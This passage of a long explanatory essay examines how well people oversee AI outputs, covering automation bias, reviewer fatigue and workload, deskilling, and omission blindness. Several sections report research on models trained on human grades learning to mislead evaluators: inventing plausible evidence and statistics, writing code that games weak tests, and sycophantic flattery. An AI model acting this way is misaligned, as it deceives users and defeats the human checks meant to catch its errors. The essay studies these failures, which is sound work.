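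The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. But even when estimates move closer to the truth overall, some can cross to the wrong side of 25%, and for a patient near that line, that matters more than the average improvement.

The experts gave up as many correct answers with the countdown as without it (19 each). The wrong answers they switched to were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could be chance. There is firmer evidence that the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates when time was short. More experienced experts moved less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI moved more, so a reviewer's confidence in an assisted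 answer isn't a good reason to skip a second check.

### Rejecting answers that were right

The pathologists also made the opposite error. Rosbach and colleagues observed that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Experience protected them from some bad advice, but it may also have led them to reject some good advice.

Beck's reviewers did worst on a table where the AI's suggested figure was correct. The table came from a BlackBerry report, and judging it required knowing that companies can count the emissions from their electricity in two ways, by the average for the local grid or by the particular power they have contracted to buy. Only 21% of reviewers accepted the figure, which anyone who trusted the AI blindly would have accepted. Because only three of the seven scored figures were correct, this table alone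 adds about 26 percentage points to the average rate of overcorrection.

Distrust can also come from experience. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans. In the prescribing cases with correct alerts, the medical students still overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous drug 8% of the time.

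Trials with doctors suggest that rejecting good advice from AI could lead to worse decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they didn't automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis, but again doctors with AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone.

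If doctors accepted the AI's advice exactly when it was right, they would do better than the AI, because they would keep its correct answers and fix some of its mistakes. They evidently don't do this, though the results don't show whether they mostly rejected good advice, accepted bad advice or asked the wrong questions. These doctors also consulted the AI while working on a case, rather than approving a finished answer.

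Warning reviewers to be more suspicious may only replace missed errors with rejected good answers. Suppose a model gets five of 100 replies about warfarin wrong. A trusting pharmacist catches two of the five and rejects two of the 95 good replies. A suspicious one catches four but rejects 19 good ones. The suspicious pharmacist objects more readily, but the two are about equally good at telling right replies from wrong ones, according to a standard measure from psychology that separates this ability from readiness to object. To catch four errors without rejecting 19 good replies, either would need to know more about warfarin or have better evidence to check the replies against.

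## How training on grades makes errors harder to see

In those experiments, the errors stayed the same however many people missed them. But training on grades changes which errors a model makes, because the model learns to give more of the kinds of replies that graders approve, including wrong replies whose errors the graders didn't notice.

Suppose a model writes 100 replies about warfarin. Eighty are right, ten contain an obvious error, such as the wrong drug name, and ten contain a subtle one, such as slightly too relaxed advice about a bruise. The pharmacist approves all the right replies and catches nine of the obvious errors but only three of the subtle ones. She therefore approves 88 replies, including one with an obvious error and seven with subtle errors. If the developer trains the model to write replies like those 88, its error rate falls from 20% to 9%. But the pharmacist's undercorrection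 rate rises from 40% to about 63%, because most of the remaining errors are subtle ones, which she usually misses.

On these numbers the training is still worthwhile, since the errors she misses fall from 8 in 100 replies to about 6. It would do harm if the model also learned to make its wrong replies more convincing. If a confident tone led her to miss all the remaining errors, 9 in 100 replies would reach patients with an error, more than the 8 before training.

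Reinforcement learning can push a model that way without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, from the grade a hurried person gives and from the reward model's prediction of that grade. A reward model trained on the pharmacist's approvals learns to score the subtly wrong replies highly, because she approved most of them. Training then favours whatever scores well. Sometimes the resulting text scores well but people clearly dislike it, which developers can spot and fix. The problem is more serious when people like the text too but the answers are no better. The next graders then see errors that training has, in effect, selected for getting past graders.

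Demonstrations don't create this pressure. Fine-tuning on the pharmacist's replies makes the model more likely to write what she wrote, whether or not a grader would approve it. If she wrongly believes that a spreading bruise can wait a week, the model learns that too. But a subtle mistake has no advantage over an obvious one, and the model copies each about as often as she makes it. (A developer who discards demonstrations that reviewers dislike brings back some of the selection, though only among replies that people have already written.)

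### Confident answers hide their errors

Training can exploit graders' blind spots only if many graders share them. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 responses, most of them from language models. Another group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A refusal to answer lowered the rating by 0.95 points and a formatting mistake by 0.76, but a factual error lowered it by only 0.35. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalize a formatting mistake about twice as much as a factual error. Some raters may not have noticed the factual errors, which take effort to check, but the effect on the reward model would be the same.

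In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, again marked the errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 responses themselves.

| Tone of the responses | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers |
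|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Normal | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The assertive responses had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The researchers' figures come from about 60 responses for each tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the sizes of the differences are rough. The direction is a problem for training because assertive responses also got higher ratings. The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

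They also found that graders are easy to prime. When people had to look for the listed errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely. A checklist might therefore make the pharmacist pay more attention to facts, but it would also steer her towards the errors its writer had thought of. Graders' overall impressions also affected which errors they marked. When a response answered the wrong question, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although its facts were no worse.

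### Testing the loop on readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model makes its errors harder for people to catch. They began with two small models fine-tuned on demonstrations, one for reading comprehension and one for programming, then trained them further with rewards meant to resemble human grades. They compared each model before and after the reward training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' replies. There weren't enough human grades for programming, so the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for the problem. The team chose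 this rule because evaluators in a pilot had typically judged programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

The readers were 35 experienced English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers were ten students who had ten minutes and could run the code. The team had already dropped people who were careless or agreed with everything, and it paid more for correct judgments. Nobody knew which model had produced an answer.

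| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Undercorrection, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the rises in undercorrection as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points from the first and last rows. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers. The undercorrection rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the later model wasn't facing harder questions. Evaluators approved more answers overall after training, but correctness barely changed, and in the first row their judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

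The evaluators tried as hard with the trained models as with the originals, but the output had changed. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The original reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, or invented evidence that made no sense, whereas the trained model argued consistently and invented plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, which the code often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

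### What the critics found

Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, but most people would need about fifteen to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. They therefore had to rely on the model's argument or search the passage for its quotations. This setup imitates hurried grading fairly well, but it provides little evidence about how an expert with time to check would perform.

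Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more basic problem in the code. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The language model saw only about the first 482 tokens of it during training, and GPT-4o judged this too little to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. A model in that position can raise its reward only by getting better at sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

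Using the original code, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the part of the result that needs no human evaluators, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So cutting the passage explains most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

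According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team regards the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, since real graders often can't check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts. The critics repaired only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how many wrong answers people would accept from the repaired model.

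The two teams' results fit together fairly well. When the reward depends on whether an answer is right, and the model can find the right answer, it mostly learns to be right. If either condition fails, the remaining way to earn reward is to persuade the grader. Wen's reading experiment caused such a failure by hiding the passage, but a very difficult task could have the same effect with nothing hidden. The size of the effect in that experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but models could well learn to persuade in the same way on tasks too hard for people to check.

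### Evidence from later work

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and counted empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's responses a perfect rating, but all four also became substantially more common on the paper's marketplace test. This supports the idea that ratings can rise for the wrong reasons, though these counts don't show how many false claims people went on to believe.

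Most other evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Graders were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training against preference models sometimes made responses more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval has misled people in real products, but they attribute this to feedback from ordinary users. Paid annotators may be harder to flatter, since the answers they grade aren't about them.

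Neither line of work repeats Wen's central measurement, the share of wrong answers that people accept before and after training. For current models, the evidence that training on grades produces pleasing but unreliable text is stronger than the evidence that it makes reviewers miss a particular number of extra errors.

### Why later candidates become more alike

Graders also seem to like familiar text for its own sake. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and links it to older findings in psychology that people like things they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

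The paper tested how typicality affects helpfulness ratings using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The measure of typicality was the probability that a base model, one with no post-training, gave to each response. When one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, it had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating, compared with about 41% for the other. The paper reports this difference as 17–19 percentage points.

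In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one 4–12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparison didn't control for correctness and AI supplied some of the preferences. Even in HelpSteer, typical text might be clearer or better organised, and preferring it for those reasons wouldn't be a bias.

If the bias is real, its effect on training follows from the formula given earlier for the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as the answer's real value plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, where α is the strength of the bias. For answers of equal value, this gives

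new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β)

where β is again the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose three equally good replies start at 50%, 30% and 20%, with α at 0.4 and β at 0.2. The exponent is 3, and the replies end up at about 78%, 17% and 5%. The graders thought all three equally useful, but training has nearly removed one of them.

The bias can even outweigh a real improvement. In the earlier example, 2% of replies included the warning signs of bleeding, and an extra point of reward raised that to 75%. If including the warning makes a reply 49 times less typical, the same bias costs it about 1.6 points, more than the point it gains. The share then falls to about 0.13%. Among 1,000 pairs of later candidates, only two or three would differ on the warning, compared with 39 before, so graders would have almost no chance to reward it. (The α here is only for illustration.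 The measured values, 0.57 and 0.65, use the average probability per token and don't fit directly into this calculation.)

Models lose variety during post-training. Zhang and colleagues had versions of one 70-billion-parameter model continue poems, and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 10.8% after training on preferences. In another test, a model was asked five times for a joke about cars and told the same joke, about a fork in the road, each time.

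More than half of the original variety was lost before preference training began, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Studies disagree about which stage causes the loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After alignment, 40–79% of questions in a truthfulness test drew answers that all meant much the same thing. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues attribute the sameness to the fixed templates that mark whose turn it is in a chat, and found that it persisted even with more random sampling.

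Sameness is harmless when a question has one right answer. Patients, for example, should get consistent advice about doses. Sameness does more damage when all the candidate answers leave out the same thing. Developers can recover some variety by asking for it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Training can also protect unusual answers, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps rare, high-quality responses in the training data. Both remedies work only if the model produces the missing content at least occasionally.

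### Whether better checking breaks the loop

Better graders would prevent some of these errors. More time would surely have helped Wen's readers, since people without a time limit produced the gold labels for the same passages. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained, well-paid annotators and careful ways of combining several people's judgments. But adding more graders cancels only the mistakes they don't share. If most pharmacists trust a confident tone, asking ten of them will make the reward model favor confident answers more strongly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

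Checkable rewards go further by replacing the grader's impression with a test of the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, undercorrection rose much less than it had with the imitation grades, and the programmers' confidence became a better guide to whether the code worked. These results are good evidence that the choice of reward matters, whatever else was wrong with the set-up.

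It also shows how much depends on what the check covers. The reward that had made the code misleading was automatic and objective, but it covered only two easy tests out of 34. A rubric for warfarin replies could have the same weakness. If it gives credit for mentioning bleeding, a vague sentence about bleeding may score as high as a useful warning.

Developers also need to judge such remedies by something other than whether people like the results. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) asked 15 people to compare explanations from a small model trained with partly checkable rewards and from the same model without fine-tuning. The participants more often preferred the trained model's format and reasoning, but they might also have preferred a model that had only become more persuasive. Counting the planted errors that people catch would be a better test. AI critics,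 which can help a grader find flaws, need the same test, because a model trained on a critic's verdicts will tend to keep the errors the critic misses.

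## Fatigue, workload and loss of skill among reviewers

As training changes the errors that reviewers face, the reviewers change too. A pharmacist who rejects a dangerous reply about warfarin at nine in the morning may approve the same reply at four in the afternoon, or after two months in the job. Such lapses have at least four possible causes, though people tend to blame fatigue for all of them. Her attention may drift within a session. After weeks of repetition, she may give the usual verdict out of habit. She may have too little time for each reply, even when she is rested. And if she spends months approving replies without writing any, she may lose some of the knowledge she needs to judge them. A break should help with drifting attention, but it won't restore a lost skill or give her more time per reply.

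### Rare errors and drifting attention

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In the classic experiment on drifting attention, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

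Mackworth's double jumps were over in an instant, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer chooses to move on. A draft reply also stays on the screen, so a pharmacist who notices that her mind has wandered can reread the paragraph. Her performance may therefore decline less over a session than Mackworth's results suggest.

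People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare, and this low-prevalence effect probably matters more for reviewing. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it by having people search pictures for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

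Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical conditions, where very few images show cancer. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, so the difference can't be due to harder cases.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may come from unfamiliarity, since a player who has seen an item only twice may not recognize it. Similarly, a model might make a mistake of some kind in 5% of its replies but treat a spreading bruise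 as routine in only one reply in 2,000.

People may miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of the misses. Some misses are hasty, and people can catch those if allowed to correct their last answer. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and much of the research on reducing it has had little success.

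This problem should grow as a model improves and its errors become rarer. If Wolfe's percentages applied to the pharmacist, she would miss 35 of the 500 errors when half of 1,000 replies were wrong, and three of the ten when 1% were wrong. Patients would be far better off with the better model, but she would catch only one error for every 143 replies she read, compared with about one in every two before. At 20 seconds a reply, she would read for about 48 minutes between catches. Her employer might reasonably wonder whether the work is worth paying for, even though she would still miss three in ten errors.

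These percentages come from searches for targets that people could recognise by sight. Errors in a reply are more varied, and finding some of them requires reasoning about what is missing, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Approving quickly is also often sensible when errors are rare, for the reasons in Lijo's calculation of when a reviewer should stop checking. It becomes dangerous when the harm from one missed error far outweighs the time saved.

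People who write from scratch can miss rare cases too. The mammographers were making their own diagnoses, not checking a machine's, and a pharmacist who answers every message herself may likewise overlook the one in 300 that describes an emergency. But a reviewer has to look for model errors as well as emergencies, and the errors become rarer with each better model, while the emergencies don't. A wandering mind also interferes more obviously with writing than with reviewing, because the pharmacist has to take in the question to write a relevant reply but can click "approve" while thinking about something else.

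### Weeks of the same labels

Over time, a grader may start to give the same answer without properly considering each item. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, call this straightlining, a term from survey research. They knew of no study that had measured fatigue in people giving feedback for reinforcement learning.

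The nearest recent evidence comes from a small labelling project described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students, all native speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral and so on. They worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly ten weeks, and the software recorded the time of every label.

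Agreement among the students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Their runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought.

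That may be right, but the study followed only three students, and the trend was clear in only two of them. The tweets could also have lengthened the runs. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, runs average 1.5 tweets, and if one of the labels disappears, they average 2. A late batch with few positive tweets would therefore produce longer runs even from attentive students. But such a batch should have affected all three students similarly, so it probably doesn't explain the whole change.

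The students' timetable could instead explain the falling agreement. Their agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. Students working side by side might also have discussed the tweets, although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software. Later batches were more spread out, and the last took a month and ran into preparation for the end of the semester. Long gaps, academic pressure and weeks of repetition therefore increased together, and a study of three people can't separate their effects.

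A developer who checked only for rushing would have missed the decline in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but their largest speed-up came while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress can change which replies people prefer, but they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Most public evidence of strain comes from workers who moderate disturbing content or label it for safety. Reports on data work more broadly describe low pay, insecure contracts, high volumes of work and limited support. Those conditions make the proposal plausible, but preference datasets usually lack the information needed to test it, such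 as how long a person had been working, when they took breaks and how many items they had to finish.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why a modest effect could matter if many graders shared it. Suppose 20% of grades come from strained people, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the more soothing of two equally good replies. The soothing reply then wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Hiring more graders under the same conditions doesn't remove those three points, because the strained ones all lean the same way. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the difference. With the drift penalty β at 0.2, as in the earlier examples, a model trained to the optimum would give the soothing reply about 65% of the time. The 20% and the 15 points are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real values.

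Repetition presumably tires writers too, and a tired pharmacist may start pasting in the same paragraph for every patient. Grading may be the duller job, though the evidence is slight. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which people who told a learning program what to do kept participating longer than people who only evaluated what it had done. But how long people participate doesn't measure how good their feedback is.

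### When work arrives faster than people can check it

Even a well-rested reviewer can do badly if she has too little time. This was probably part of the problem for Wen's readers, who had three minutes per answer. There is little public data on how long paid graders get per comparison, so the best evidence on workload comes from software companies, whose systems log each review.

Programmers normally submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the company had reached the target, and about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

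The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. This is how the company's reviewing changed over the study:

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
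| A person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People handled the extra load mostly by approving more rather than examining more. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

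Reviewers don't seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, a person was as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. AI-written changes also drew slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. So the decline looks more like a result of volume than of excessive trust in AI.

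A silent approval can still be careful, since a good change may need no comment. The share of changes the company had to undo also didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that people skipped might rarely have caught errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that these short-term measures don't capture hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain, so some damage could take longer to appear.

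Public code shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed over the period. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people were responsible for it.

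For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain why their code was getting less review than other people's at that time.

The volume of requests may also help explain why Claude Code's users approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of plans. One plan can cover dozens of commands, so users have fewer plans than commands to review and may give each plan more thought. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

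Too little time also harms writing, as the eye doctors' very short replies suggest. But hurried writing is easier to detect than hurried reviewing, because the replies get shorter, while a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one. A manager who doubles a writer's quota will also soon see a backlog, because people can only write so fast, whereas a reviewer can meet almost any quota by reading less.

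### Whether people who stop writing become worse judges

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

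After the system arrived, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The main comparison covers only examinations without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

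However, the doctors had also become much busier. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed places for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra work may explain the fall. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

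A trial in Norway has since tested the same idea more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

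| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill. The less experienced ones found more polyps while they had AI, and their rate afterwards was indistinguishable from their starting rate once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors. For the experienced doctors, a small loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. But AI hadn't clearly helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

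The Polish result with AI is also a reason for caution. Trials have typically found that AI raises adenoma detection by about eight points, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think lost skill could explain this, with AI compensating for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload or lower-risk patients would also have reduced detection throughout the later period, with or without AI. The Norwegian trial is probably the better guide because it followed its doctors for longer and removed the AI altogether, although it included only 13 doctors.

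There is stronger evidence that AI help can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. AI didn't make people significantly faster, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. To measure the skills someone needs to check code written by AI, the quiz tested whether people could find faults in code, read it and understand the ideas behind it. It didn't test whether they could write code. The largest gap was on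 finding faults. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

Other experiments had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse afterwards on their own. The harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the rest on a surprise test 45 days later.

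A trainee pharmacist who only ever approves drafts may never learn to recognise a bad one, while an experienced pharmacist who moves from writing to reviewing may keep most of her knowledge, at least for some months. How the trainee uses the drafts probably matters too. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the groups that asked the AI for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who repeatedly had it check and fix their code averaged 24%. These groups had only two to seven members each, and people chose how to use the AI, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. In a small study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it.

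None of these experiments compares people who write with people who only review. A direct test would randomly assign trained pharmacists to write replies or approve drafts for six months, then have both groups check the same set of drafts with planted errors. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but those doctors still examined every patient themselves, with AI assistance. Someone who only approves finished answers gives up much more of the work, so she may lose more skill than they did.

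## Whether judging narrows what overseers notice and imagine

A skilled, rested pharmacist with plenty of time can still overlook what a reply leaves out. Candidate B warned the patient about bleeding but named no safer painkiller and no warning signs. The pharmacist had included both in her own reply, which she wrote from the question alone. If she had been judging B instead, she might have thought of neither, because nothing in B would have reminded her of them.

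Noticing here means spotting that B doesn't mention any warning signs. Imagining means being able to think of a different kind of reply after reading B, such as one that first asks how long the back has hurt. People can do one without the other. For example, an editor may see that an opening paragraph lacks a date but be unable to think of another way to open.

A grader who picks between two replies can't record a gap they share, even if she notices it. Noticing gaps therefore matters most when she rates, comments or edits. She needs imagination most when she writes a rubric or a demonstration, because she has to go beyond what the model already produces.

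### Causes missing from a diagram

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice what a diagram leaves out. The diagram was a fault tree, which sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, in this case for cars that won't start. It had six branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures.

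Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the whole tree attributed 39% of failures to those three causes and about 8% to other problems. The students with the shortened tree should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

| Who estimated | Branches missing from their tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
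|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students had more help than most graders get, because the instructions warned them that the branches probably didn't cover everything and the form had a line for whatever was missing. They still moved most of the omitted causes' share to the causes named on the form, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

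The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gap as the students, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same shortened tree moved 16%. These percentages are rough, because only 13 mechanics saw the whole tree and 16 saw the shortened one. Expertise probably helped, but the mechanics still left more than half of the gap unfilled.

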